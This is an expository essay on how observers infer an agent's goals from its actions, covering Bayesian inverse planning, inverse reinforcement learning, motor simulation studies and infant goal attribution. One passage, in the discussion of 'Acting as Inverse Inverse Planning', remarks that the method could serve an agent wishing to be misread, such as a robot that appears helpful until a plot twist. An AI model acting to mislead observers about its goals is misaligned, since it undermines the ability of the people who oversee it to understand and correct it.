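# Inferring what an agent is trying to do by watching it, from humans to alien agents

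## How can an observer get from an action to a goal?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to bring about from what it does. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. For example, a cyclist who sees a driver glance over her shoulder expects the car to change lanes. Psychologists study how people make these inferences, and since about 2000 computer scientists have written algorithms to infer goals from recorded behaviour. Most of this work concerns agents who resemble the observer, or agents whose way of making choices the researcher already knows. It is harder to say whether an observer can still infer goals when the agent is an animal, a machine or, at the extreme, an alien. The answer depends on what the everyday ability relies on.

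Here, the observer watches the observed agent act and infers its goal. Either can be a human, an animal or a machine.

A man presses the handle of a front door, the door stays shut, and he pats his coat pockets and then his trousers. Almost anyone watching would conclude that he is looking for his keys and wants to get in. But an observer sees only his movements. From them she infers a goal (to be inside the house), a belief (that the keys are somewhere on him), a preference (he would sooner search his pockets than break a window) and possibly a mistake. If she can see the keys through the window, lying on the hall table, she decides that he has forgotten where he put them. She still thinks he wants to get in, because his false belief explains why he is searching his pockets.

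An observer therefore has to adjust several assumptions about the agent at once, and a change in one can offset a change in another. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, describe someone trying to find a good restaurant by watching where a friend goes. Following the friend makes sense only if she is hungry and knows a good place, so the observer has to work out what she wants and what she knows together.

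*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) starts with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns, and runs the other way. She may just be erratic, she may have changed her mind about where she was going, or she may have had an errand to do first, such as posting a letter, and has now done it. An observer can't tell which from the turn alone.

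### From words to a formula

A policy describes what an agent does in every situation. A reward function represents the agent's goals and preferences by giving each situation and action a number for how much the agent wants it. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including the agent's biases and mistakes. Researchers usually define these within a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible situations, the possible actions, the probability that a given action leads from one situation to another, and the reward function.

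In inverse planning, an observer works backward from an agent's actions to its goal by asking which goal would have made those actions likely, given how the agent plans. The assumption about how the agent plans matters most. Baker and colleagues use a principle from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that people expect an agent to choose the actions that achieve its desires most efficiently, given its beliefs. Even with that principle, they call the problem "ill-posed", because a few seconds of movement are compatible with many states of mind, and the observer needs a good deal of prior knowledge to narrow them down.

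In symbols, inverse planning is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability that the agent has a certain goal, given the actions the observer has seen. P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave that goal before seeing the actions. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for every goal on her list, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to 1.

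To calculate the likelihood of an action given a goal, an observer needs some model of the agent's planner, which turns goals into actions. Baker and colleagues also make the calculation depend on the environment, because going around a wall is the shortest route if the wall is solid but not if it has a gap. They assume that the agent sees everything, so they leave its beliefs out of the calculation. Ying and colleagues include beliefs by computing the joint probability of the goal and the belief given the actions, which makes the calculation longer but doesn't change its form.

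### Two doors and a corridor

The formula applies, for example, to a figure standing in a corridor with door A on the right and door B on the left. A step to the right takes the figure one step closer to door A and one step farther from door B. The observer knows that the figure wants one of the doors but has no idea which, so each gets a prior of 0.5.

She also needs a planner. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

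P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The inverse temperature β sets how strictly the agent chooses the best action. If β is very large, the agent almost always chooses the best action, and if β is 0, it picks at random. In this example, β is 1, and a step is worth +1 if it brings the figure nearer to the door it wants and −1 if it takes the figure farther away.

If the figure wants door A, a step right has weight exp(1), about 2.72, and a step left has weight exp(−1), about 0.37. The probability of a step right is 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.37), or 0.88. If the figure wants door B, the weights swap, and the probability of a step right is 0.12. The priors are equal and cancel, so after one step to the right, the observer should put the probability that the figure wants door A at 0.88.

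A second step to the right multiplies the likelihoods again: 0.88 × 0.88 is about 0.78 for door A, and 0.12 × 0.12 is about 0.014 for door B. The probability that door A is the goal is now 0.98. Each step right multiplies the odds in favour of door A by exp(2β), which is about 7.4 here, and each step left divides them by the same factor. A different prior changes the starting point. If the observer had thought door A was a broom cupboard and given it only a one-in-ten chance, the probability would have been 0.45 after one step right and 0.86 after two.

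In the next example, the corridor, the priors and the two steps stay the same, and only the planner changes. The figure now chooses the worse action as reliably as the Boltzmann-rational agent chooses the better one, which amounts to setting β to −1. It steps right with probability 0.12 if it wants door A and 0.88 if it wants door B. After two steps to the right, the formula gives door B a probability of 0.98.

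| How the observer thinks the figure chooses | Probability of door A after one step right | After two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the better action (β = 1) | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| The better action slightly more often (β = 0.25) | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| At random (β = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Usually the worse action (β = −1) | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Every row uses the same observed behaviour, but the verdict depends on the assumed planner. An observer who assumes the wrong planner can be just as confident as one who assumes the right one. Watching for longer doesn't help her, because an agent that wants door A and chooses well has the same probability of taking each step as an agent that wants door B and chooses badly. Further steps only make each observer surer of her own reading.

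The milder rows of the table are the realistic ones, since nobody expects to meet a creature that gets everything backwards. Baker and colleagues point out that an observer who assumes people pursue one fixed goal can explain the woman's sudden turn in the street only by giving her a low β, which means treating her behaviour as noisy. If the observer allows that goals can change, or that people run errands on the way to somewhere else, the same turn looks sensible. How rational an agent looks therefore depends partly on which goals the observer has considered.

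It is also unclear what the randomness in the Boltzmann rule represents. The natural reading is that the agent makes mistakes. Economists use the same formula to estimate preferences from choices over time, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that they interpret it differently. In their models, the agent always takes the best available action, and its choices look random only because the observer sees less of the situation than the agent does. If a figure wants door A but steps left, it may have made a mistake, or it may have been avoiding a puddle the observer couldn't see. The formula gives the same probabilities under both interpretations, so a good fit with the behaviour doesn't show which steps were errors.

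Human observers seem to allow for the possibility that an action was a mistake. When Ying and colleagues had people watch another player in a treasure-hunt game and deducted points for each look, the watchers looked for slightly longer than the best-fitting model did. The suggested explanation is that they wanted a step or two of extra evidence in case the last move had been a mistake.

The likelihood also assumes that the agent acts as it would if nobody were watching. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*. In their example, a baby can crawl towards candy or a cupcake. If the baby heads south, it probably wants the candy but might want the cupcake. An actor playing a baby that wants the cupcake would do better to head west, a less efficient route that makes the goal unmistakable. Chandra and colleagues generate animations this way,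 by searching for actions that will lead an inverse planner to a chosen conclusion. They use the search in storytelling to make a character's goal clearer, but it would work equally well for an agent that wanted to be misread, since it needs only a model of the observer and a conclusion to aim for. One of their own examples is a robot that appears helpful until the plot twist.

### From a list of goals to a reward function

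The observer in the corridor had a short list of goals to choose from, but what real agents want rarely fits such a list. A driver on the way to the airport wants to arrive, but she also cares about time, fuel, left turns and how unpleasant the ring road is, and these preferences affect how she drives more than where she ends up. To describe them, an observer needs a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation. A single goal is the simplest reward function. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, for example, each move carries a small penalty until the agent reaches the goal.

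Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, is the family of algorithms that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which a machine has a reward function and learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, two for an observer who knows the agent's whole policy and one for the more realistic case of an observer who has seen only some stretches of behaviour. They suggested that a machine could use IRL to learn a skill from a demonstrator, and that a scientist could use it to find out what reward an animal or other natural system is pursuing.

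Their definition assumes that the agent plans well, since the reward is to be extracted from observed, *optimal* behaviour. Even with that generous assumption, they found that a large set of reward functions fits any given policy, including one that is zero everywhere and so makes all behaviour equally good. They used rules of thumb to choose from the set, such as preferring a reward function that makes the observed policy clearly better than the alternatives.

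Copying a demonstrator works in situations the demonstrator has already faced, but a machine that infers the demonstrator's reward function can also plan for situations that no one has demonstrated. Economists infer reward functions for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the rate, so its records contain little direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what they want, and then calculated what they would do under other tax rates. Inferring the reward function is also useful for machines because people often can't write it down. It is easy to state for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but surprisingly hard to state for cleaning a table.

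Much later work on IRL builds on a version that allows for imperfect behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the exponential rule to whole paths and not to single actions:

P(path) ∝ exp(total reward along the path)

The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or number of hard left turns, and the algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the average features of the recorded behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most spread out of these, the one with maximum entropy, to avoid adding preferences that the data don't support.

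The predictions depend on whether the rule applies to whole paths or to single actions. For example, a driver might have three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. A driver who chooses at each junction, with equally good turns equally likely, takes the separate route with probability one half and each of the other two with probability one quarter. A driver who chooses among whole routes takes each with probability one third. Both drivers are approximately rational and want the same things, so the corridor example's point about planners holds even when the observer considers only reasonable models of a sensible agent.

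Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh. When the model was given the start and end of a trip, its most likely route shared on average 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver had taken, against 72 per cent for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. Ziebart's method beat the rival IRL methods by one to four percentage points. The learned weights can also be used to guess a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, which is the corridor problem applied to a city. Rawat and Rust report that researchers have since fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and they believe it to be the largest published application of IRL.

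Taxi drivers are close to the best case for inferring goals, though. The map is known, the actions are turns at junctions, and the researchers drive cars themselves, so they have a fair idea of what matters on a road.

### What can be unfamiliar about an agent

An agent can differ from its observer in its body and movement, how it makes decisions, or its aims and beliefs. Each difference makes a different part of the observer's calculation less reliable.

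With an unfamiliar body, the observer may not know which actions the agent can take, how much effort each one takes, or what it does. The corridor calculation depended on the assumptions that a step is an action and that a step right leads right. Someone who has only ever seen steering wheels will misread a sailor at a tiller, because pushing a tiller to the right turns the boat to the left. She can be right about what the sailor wants and how sensibly he chooses, and still get his intended direction backwards every time. An unfamiliar body might be a bigger problem if people understand a movement by covertly using their own ability to make it, which psychologists call motor simulation, because an observer without the right limbs would be unable to simulate the movement.

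If an agent makes decisions in an unfamiliar way, that changes the planner and therefore the likelihood. The agent may look one move ahead or a thousand, give in to temptations it would rather resist, or follow a fixed routine that once served a purpose. The table above shows what happens when an observer guesses wrong about how the agent decides.

An observer's prior may leave out an unfamiliar goal. This is easy to overlook because the probabilities add up to 1 across the goals on her list, whether or not the true goal is among them. If the figure in the corridor is walking right to get warm by a radiator, an observer with only the two doors on her list will still give door A a probability of 0.98. Unfamiliar beliefs cause similar errors. If the figure wants door A but wrongly believes it is on the left, he will walk left, and an observer who assumes that everyone can see where the doors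 are will conclude that he wants door B.

These differences come in degrees, and people differ from one another in all of them, so an unfamiliar agent need not be exotic. The differences can also be hard to tell apart. A man who keeps walking away from the door he wants may have a strange belief about the door or a strange way of choosing, and an observer may not be able to tell which from his steps. An alien agent, as the term is used here, differs from the observer in body, way of deciding, aims and beliefs all at once. An agent described as an alien may not fit this definition. Baker and colleagues told their participants that they were watching an intelligent alien species, but also told them that each alien was heading for a goal, marked the possible goals on the screen with letters, and explained that aliens could not walk through walls. The participants had very little left to infer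 about the aliens except which letter they were walking towards.

Either the agent or the observer can be the alien one. A person who studies an octopus, or reads a record of what an AI system did on a computer, may assume that the agent plans like a human and has human goals, because no other kinds come to mind. Engineers who want a machine to learn what humans value from what humans do are building an alien observer. To that machine, people have peculiar bodies, odd habits of choice and unstated aims, and it needs another source for whatever a human bystander would supply without thinking. If it watches the man patting his pockets and has no information about how people forget things, it will treat the keys on the hall table as evidence that he doesn't want to go in.

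## Do people need to share an actor's movements to understand them?

The observer in the corridor worked out the figure's goal by comparing two doors, which required an assumption about how the figure chooses. According to an influential theory in psychology, people can often skip that work when they watch other people. In this theory, when a woman sees a man reach for a cup, her brain covertly prepares the commands she would use to make the same reach. She knows what she wants when she moves like that, so she knows what he wants. If people read goals through this kind of motor simulation, an octopus's reach would mean very little to a human observer.

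The direct-matching hypothesis grew out of the discovery of mirror neurons, brain cells in macaque monkeys that respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform it. Researchers later found similar responses in the corresponding areas of the human brain. Rizzolatti and colleagues proposed that such cells translate an observed movement into the commands for making it. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) divides this process into two steps. The observer's brain first turns the movement into commands for her own limbs, and she then retrieves what those commands let her do. In the strong form of the hypothesis, an observer can recognise an action by sight alone, but only direct matching lets her understand it immediately, without further inference.

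According to the rival account, people can understand an action using only vision and memory. The observer's visual system breaks the movement down into postures and motions (fingers stretched, elbow bent, hand going from side to side) and compares them with stored descriptions of familiar actions. If they match the description of waving goodbye well enough, she recognises the action and can then draw on everything she knows about it, including its usual purpose.

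The observer's motor areas should become active on either account. On the visual account, this is because she has recognised the action or is getting ready to imitate it. Brain scans that show motor activity in someone watching an action therefore can't show which account is right. Avenanti, Candidi and Urgesi (2013) argue in *Vicarious motor activation during action perception* that researchers have to disrupt the motor system, or study people in whom it is damaged, to find out what it contributes. Pomiechowska and Csibra (2017) tested the two accounts against each other and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Motor activation during action perception depends on action interpretation*.

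Disrupting the premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movements, with magnetic stimulation makes people less sensitive to the way bodies move. But the motor and visual areas are connected, so the stimulation may also disturb the visual areas. Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, add that the motor system can influence perception without being necessary for it. Similarly, seeing a speaker's lips changes what a listener hears, but people can understand speech without seeing the speaker.

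Most of the evidence also concerns recognising which action a person is performing, which is slightly short of inferring their goal. Most familiar actions have a usual purpose, so the action often indicates the goal. But the same action can serve different goals. Someone who picks up a knife, for example, may want to cut bread or put the knife away.

### Giving infants a new movement

If people understand movements by simulating them, someone who learns a new movement should get better at understanding it in others. Three-month-old babies are good subjects for testing this, because most can't yet reach out and grasp a toy. In the "sticky mittens" procedure, researchers put Velcro mittens on a baby's hands and offer toys that stick to the mittens, so that even a clumsy swat picks up the toy.

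Sommerville, Woodward and Needham used the mittens for this purpose in 2005. *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) describes their experiment in a review of 17 studies. Three-month-olds had 200 seconds of practice with the mittens, half of the babies before the test and half after it. In the test, each baby watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys until the baby lost interest. The toys then swapped places, and the person reached either for the new toy in the old place or for the old toy in the new place. A baby who understands that the person wants a particular toy should be more surprised when the person reaches for the new toy, and so look longer, even though the arm moves exactly as before. The babies who had practised before the test did look longer at the reach for the new toy, while the others showed no such difference.

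Gerson and Woodward repeated the result in two further studies, which also included babies who had only watched. Skerry and colleagues tested something closer to inverse planning's assumption that agents act efficiently. Babies in their study saw a person reach over an obstacle for a toy, and then saw the same high, curving reach with the obstacle gone. Only babies who had practised with sticky mittens responded differently to this pointless detour than to a straight reach. Liu and colleagues later found some understanding of efficient reaching in babies with no training, but when they pooled their experiments with the earlier ones, the effect was larger in the trained babies. Practice therefore seems to strengthen this understanding but is not its only source.

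It is less clear that the babies learned a movement. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count five independent data sets on whether the mittens improve babies' own reaching and grasping. Two showed immediate improvement, one showed improvement only months later and on a different measure, and two showed none. In one of the two that showed none, four-month-olds practised for nine minutes, far longer than the 200 seconds that had been enough to change how babies saw another person's reach. Van den Berg and Gredebäck find the evidence for better social perception consistent and the evidence for better reaching weak. They call this paradoxical because the better perception is supposed to come from the better reaching.

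The mittens may work by teaching babies something visual. A baby wearing them sees, perhaps for the first time, that a toy comes away with the hand that touches it, and that this happens when she wants it to. That could help her understand other people's hands without any simulation. It might also explain why the benefit disappeared when Gerson and Woodward tested babies with toys that differed from the ones in training, since a general command for reaching ought to work for any toy. But, as van den Berg and Gredebäck acknowledge, nobody has established how the training works.

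### Watching arms without having them

A stricter test is to study people who have never been able to make the movement. In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) report eight experiments with people born with absent or severely shortened arms. As far as anyone knows, the motor cortex has no representation of a limb that never existed, and the area that would have controlled it controls neighbouring parts of the body instead. Despite some variability, these participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm actions as efficiently as other people did.

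People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it really is, but not if the position ahead would be awkward for a real arm. Researchers had taken this as a sign of motor simulation. The participants without arms also showed this bias, with the same exception, so they can't have learned it from their own joints. They presumably learned it from a lifetime of watching other people's arms.

One of the eight experiments gave mixed results. The participants watched point-light animations, films that show an actor only as a few dots at the main joints. Compared with the controls, three of the five participants recognised fewer arm actions than leg actions, while two did slightly better with arm actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded from these two that vision could be enough without simulation, even under extreme conditions. They later reanalysed the scores and found that about 30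 per cent of typical people would show a larger advantage for arm actions than these two did. They therefore recruited three more people, making eight, and compared them with the original 27 controls.

The 2023 results depended on how much the participants could see. In the first task, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors. Each clip began at a third of a second and grew longer in 14 steps, and viewers were scored on how many steps they needed to name the action. The median was 4.3 steps for people born without arms and 4.7 for the controls. The data were about six times more likely if the people born without arms were at least as good as the controls than if they were worse.

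In the second task, viewers had to name actions shown as 12 moving dots. Twenty were arm actions, such as fishing, and 20 were actions that don't depend on the arms, such as walking backwards. The seven participants who had legs recognised a median of 10 arm actions and 18 of the others, while the controls' medians were 14 and 17. This difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.008) and fairly large (η² = 0.2, or about a fifth of the variation in the analysis). The eighth participant, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the controls on both kinds of action. Both groups named nearly all of the same 20 arm actions in ordinary video (an average of 19.9 for the people born without arms and 19.5 for the controls), so the actions themselves were not obscure.

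The group was small, with eight people, and directly comparing the two groups' scores for arm actions shown as dots gave much weaker support (a Bayes factor of 1.6). Three of the eight had hands of some kind, on very short arms or close to the shoulder, and could presumably simulate some finger movements. The group's good performance on the mimed actions is therefore a little less decisive than the phrase "born without upper limbs" suggests.

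Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest two ways in which simulation could help when a picture is poor. A viewer who can't immediately tell what the dots are doing has to hold the movement in mind while she thinks, and silently copying it may help her remember it for longer, as repeating a telephone number does. In earlier work, people born without arms were worse at remembering hand postures, even for a few seconds. Copying the movement may also reveal what it is. Some people with brain damage can no longer recognise letters by sight but can still read them by tracing their shapes with a finger, because they recognise the movement of writing.

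A defender of the motor theory can reply that people who grow up without arms may compensate by developing unusually good visual perception of arms. Their success at recognising actions would then show how flexible the brain is, and most people might still rely on simulation. Vannuscorps and Caramazza consider this possible but unlikely, partly because people who lose their motor abilities as adults can also recognise actions normally. One patient, J.R., had a progressive disease that damaged many of the areas that control movement. Over three years, his ability to perform actions declined, while he continued to recognise them as quickly and accurately as healthy people. Other patients with damage to the motor system do have trouble recognising actions, but their damage usually extends well beyond that system.

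Faces provide a similar case. Vannuscorps and colleagues tested 11 people with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that paralyses the face from birth, on five difficult tests of recognising facial expressions. Two of them met a strict standard for typical performance, scoring no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the average of a control group of 25 highly educated young adults on every test. They also made the same kinds of mistakes as the controls. If efficient recognition required a working face, nobody with the syndrome should have met that standard. The other nine people's lower scores have several possible causes, because the syndrome often affects eyesight and other abilities as well.

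A missing limb does seem to affect some judgements about bodies. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, asked people whether a pictured hand was a left or a right hand. People born with one hand made more errors than people with two, and more than people who had lost a hand later. But telling left hands from right is quite different from inferring what someone wants, and other studies of people born without hands have found little or no difference on similar left-or-right tasks.

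### People with the same limbs who move differently

Two people with identical limbs can still move them differently, and the differences may matter to someone trying to read their intentions. The kinematics of a movement are its measurable features, such as speed, acceleration and jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. These can reveal what a person plans to do next. For example, people reach for an object more slowly when they will have to put it down on a small target than when the target is large, so an observer could guess where the object is going before the hand has closed on it. *Atypical basic movement kinematics in autism spectrum conditions* (Cook, Blakemore and Press, 2013) cites an experiment in which autistic children did not slow down for the small target, so an observer who relied on this cue would have guessed wrong about them.

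Cook and colleagues recorded 14 autistic and 15 non-autistic adults swinging an arm from side to side. The arms followed similar paths, but the autistic adults moved faster and with more jerk (on average 0.026 against 0.015 in the study's units). The differences were large, at more than one standard deviation. The autistic adults with the most unusual movements were also more likely to judge a film of a smoothly moving hand "unnatural", although only 11 people had usable data for that comparison.

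Edey and colleagues (2016) asked whether such differences cause misunderstandings. Psychologists have long tested people's ability to infer mental states by showing them cartoons in which two triangles tease, surprise or chase each other. Autistic people tend to give fewer or less fitting descriptions of what the triangles are thinking, and many researchers took this as evidence of a deficit. But non-autistic researchers or designers had made almost all of the cartoons. Edey and colleagues had autistic and non-autistic adults move the triangles themselves and then interpret one another's animations. The non-autistic adults understood animations by other non-autistic people well but had trouble with those by autistic people, which were jerkier. The autistic adults understood both kinds about equally well. Edey and colleagues suspected that people do better when an animation moves as they would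 have moved it, but they did not measure this directly.

Schuster, Fraser and colleagues (2021) tested whether people interpret an animation more accurately when its movements resemble their own, in *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution*. They collected animations from 51 members of the public, who moved two triangles around a touchscreen to depict mocking, seducing, surprising, following or fighting. Another 37 people made their own animations of the same words, then watched some of the first group's and rated how well each one fitted each word. Accuracy was the rating for the intended word minus the average rating for the other four. For each animation, the researchers also calculated how much its jerk differed from that of the viewer's own version.

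Viewers were more accurate when the difference in jerk was smaller. For the three mental-state words, the estimated effect of this difference was −0.38, with a 95 per cent credible interval that barely excludes zero (−0.72 to −0.03). The jerkiness of the animation itself had a larger estimated effect, −1.03, regardless of who was watching. Most of the similarity effect came from mocking. For seducing and surprising, the estimates were in the opposite direction but were too uncertain to support a conclusion. Similarity in how the triangles rotated and accelerated also helped with the mental-state words.

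This fits motor simulation and the visual account about equally well. People see their own movements all their lives, and Cook and colleagues point out that babies spend much of their time watching their own limbs. Someone who moves jerkily has therefore seen a lot of jerky movement, and may recognise it by eye. Two people who animate mocking in the same way may also just have the same idea of what mocking looks like. Since all 37 viewers made their own animations before they rated anyone else's, they may have had their own versions in mind while rating.

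A larger study suggests that movement plays an even smaller role. In *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) tested 97 people in four groups, made up of autistic and non-autistic adults in the United Kingdom and in Japan. Each participant animated six words and, on average three to four months later, rated 144 animations from all four groups on scales from 0 to 100.

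The UK results followed the same pattern as in 2016. Non-autistic adults were about 9 points less accurate with animations by autistic people than with those by non-autistic people (credible interval from −15.6 to −1.6). For the mental-state words alone, the gap was about 7 points and the interval included zero. Autistic adults again had no clear advantage with animations by other autistic people. In Japan, non-autistic adults read both groups' animations about equally well, with an estimated difference of 0.2 points on the mental-state words.

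Similar movement helped only in part of the data. Among UK viewers, accuracy fell by about 2 points for each standard deviation of extra difference in jerk between viewer and animator, though the interval again barely excluded zero. The benefit of similarity was concentrated in autistic people's animations of words with no mental state, such as following or searching. Japanese viewers showed no benefit. Autistic and non-autistic participants did not differ in average jerk this time, but autistic people in the UK varied more from one to another. That variety may explain why they found each other no easier to read, since there was no single autistic way of moving for them to recognise. Autistic viewers in the UK were also better at reading animations by Japanese autistic people than those by autistic people in their own country, which similarity would not predict.

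It is unclear why Japan was different. Schuster and colleagues suggest that Japanese autistic adults may have learned to imitate the movements others expect, or that growing up with anime and mascots for almost everything gives people practice in seeing objects as characters. They also think a test designed in Western countries may not measure the same ability elsewhere. The cross-cultural comparisons of overall accuracy were exploratory, so another team would need to repeat them before anyone relies on them.

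The UK results are still a useful warning about misreading within one species. A non-autistic viewer and an autistic animator have the same limbs, live in the same country and are thinking about the same word, yet the viewer does worse than she would with an animator from her own group. In Bayesian terms, she gets her likelihoods from the movements she has learned to associate with teasing, and she uses them for everyone. When they don't fit the person she is watching, she can easily blame that person. Researchers did something similar for years when they showed autistic people cartoons by non-autistic animators and attributed the low scores to the viewers alone. But there is little evidence that jerk in particular causes the misreading, and the groups may equally have different ideas of what teasing involves.

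### Required, helpful or incidental

In *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, Ostarek and Bottini (2021) ask whether simulation is strictly necessary for understanding, useful but not necessary, or present without contributing anything. They conclude that the evidence goes against strict necessity for motor simulation. This is hard to dispute, because some people recognise actions they have never been able to perform.

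It is harder to tell whether motor simulation is useful or incidental. The results for familiar actions in plain view can be explained without it. For degraded views, the point-light results suggest that it helps noticeably, since the participants without arms recognised about four fewer arm actions out of 20 than the controls. Vannuscorps and Caramazza now propose that people have several routes to recognising an action and that performance depends on the best one available. On this account, simulation adds nothing when the action is clearly visible but might help when it is hard to see.

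However, the participants without arms had spent decades watching other people move theirs, so the studies show that an observer with plenty of visual experience doesn't need to share the movement. Ostarek and Bottini note that such people may run visual simulations in place of motor ones. A person watching an octopus for the first time has no stored description of its movements and can't copy them with her own limbs. Vannuscorps and Caramazza would expect simulation to be most useful in this situation, because the action is too unfamiliar to recognise by sight, but this is also when her body is least able to provide it.

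She can still use the setting. People recognise unfamiliar or ambiguous actions more easily when they can see where the action takes place, and she would learn more from a crab in front of the octopus than from the curl of its arm. Infants attribute goals even to moving shapes and boxes, which have no limbs to match with their own.

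## How do people read the goals of things that do not move like humans?

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) tested whether people see goals in things that look nothing like a person. They filmed a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, moving in and around a rectangle, part of which opened and shut like a door. They showed the film, about two and a half minutes long, to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened.

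Only one student described the shapes in geometric terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" by the end. Two students saw birds, and most of the others saw people. In a typical account, a man has arranged to meet a girl, but she turns up with another man. The two men fight, and the first man then corners her in a room until the second one gets the door open. The shapes have no limbs or faces, so viewers would have had very little to copy through motor simulation.

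Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and these students agreed closely about the shapes' personalities. All but one used words such as "aggressive", "bully" or "mean" for the large triangle. When asked why the disc went into the house, 33 said it was frightened or looking for shelter. Half thought the triangles were two men fighting over a woman.

But the students' interpretations could not be right or wrong, since a cardboard triangle doesn't want anything. Heider and Simmel knew this and were studying which features of the film led to which interpretation. They had also planned the film as a story. Their list of scenes describes the triangles fighting and the large one giving chase, because they found a purely geometrical description too complicated. The students may therefore have been working out what two human film-makers meant to show.

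A third group of 44 students watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One student saw a prisoner escaping his executioner, another saw parents quarrelling over a child, and a third saw a man struggling with Fate. The moving shapes still looked like agents even though nobody had planned the reversed order of events, but the students no longer agreed on the agents' goals.

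Very little movement is enough to make a shape look alive. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023), a review of this research, lists the main cues as starting to move without a push, changing speed, and changing direction without hitting anything. These cues work even for a single object on an empty screen. A short line that changes course looks more alive if it also turns to point in its new direction. Babies a few days old prefer to look at shapes that move in these ways.

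### A hand and a rod

Some early experiments suggested that babies attribute goals only to people. In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward introduced the toy-swapping test later used in the sticky-mittens studies. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) reports that babies in her experiment expected a hand to keep reaching for the same toy, but showed no such expectation for a rod or a mechanical claw. In a later study, they did not show it even for a human hand if the hand wore a metallic glove.

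Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, found a similar difference in older children. Children aged 18 months watched an adult try and fail to do something with an object. When given the object, they tended to do what the adult had been trying to do. After watching a mechanical device make the same movements, children did not complete the action.

One explanation is that young children understand goals as something people have. But a rod that slides up to a toy also gives a baby very little information. It takes the only obvious route, nothing is in its way, and the baby may have no reason to think it moves by itself. *Goal representation in the infant brain* (Southgate, Begus and colleagues, 2014) cites experiments with more cues, in which babies did attribute goals to claws, rods and animated shapes.

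### A detour with a reason

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) used a cue that doesn't depend on bodies. Babies repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle, until they lost interest. The barrier then disappeared. In some of the test films the small circle made the same jump with nothing in its way, and in others it went straight to the larger circle.

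If the babies had learned only how the circle moves, they should have looked longer at the straight path, which was new to them, than at the familiar jump. Instead, they looked longer at the jump. They seem to have understood from the first films that the small circle was trying to reach the large one and jumped because it had to, so the jump no longer made sense once the barrier was gone. In experiments of this kind, babies did not come to expect the straight path if the detour had been unnecessary from the start.

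Gergely and Csibra explain these results with a principle of efficient action, a simpler version of Dennett's, in which an agent reaches its goal by the most efficient means the situation allows. It connects the action, the goal and the physical constraints, so a baby who knows two of them can work out the third. If she sees a circle jump on its way to another circle but can't see what lies between them, she can infer an obstacle.

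The principle does not mention beliefs or desires. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, illustrate this with the question of why the chicken crossed the road. One answer is that it crossed to get to the other side, and another is that it *wanted* to be on the other side. They think babies start with the first kind of answer, which they call the teleological stance, and build the second on top of it. An observer who uses the first kind needs no theory of the agent's mind, which would be very useful when the agent is unfamiliar. But she can be mistaken if the agent has a false belief.

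The principle also predicts that a strange body should not matter much. Southgate, Johnson and Csibra tested this in 2008 by showing babies an arm that bent in ways no real arm can. The babies attributed goals to it as long as it took an efficient route to the object, though they could not have made this movement themselves and had presumably never seen anyone make it. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* (Gredebäck and Melinder, 2011) cites detour experiments in which babies of six and a half months responded the same way to a walking person, a robot and a self-propelled box.

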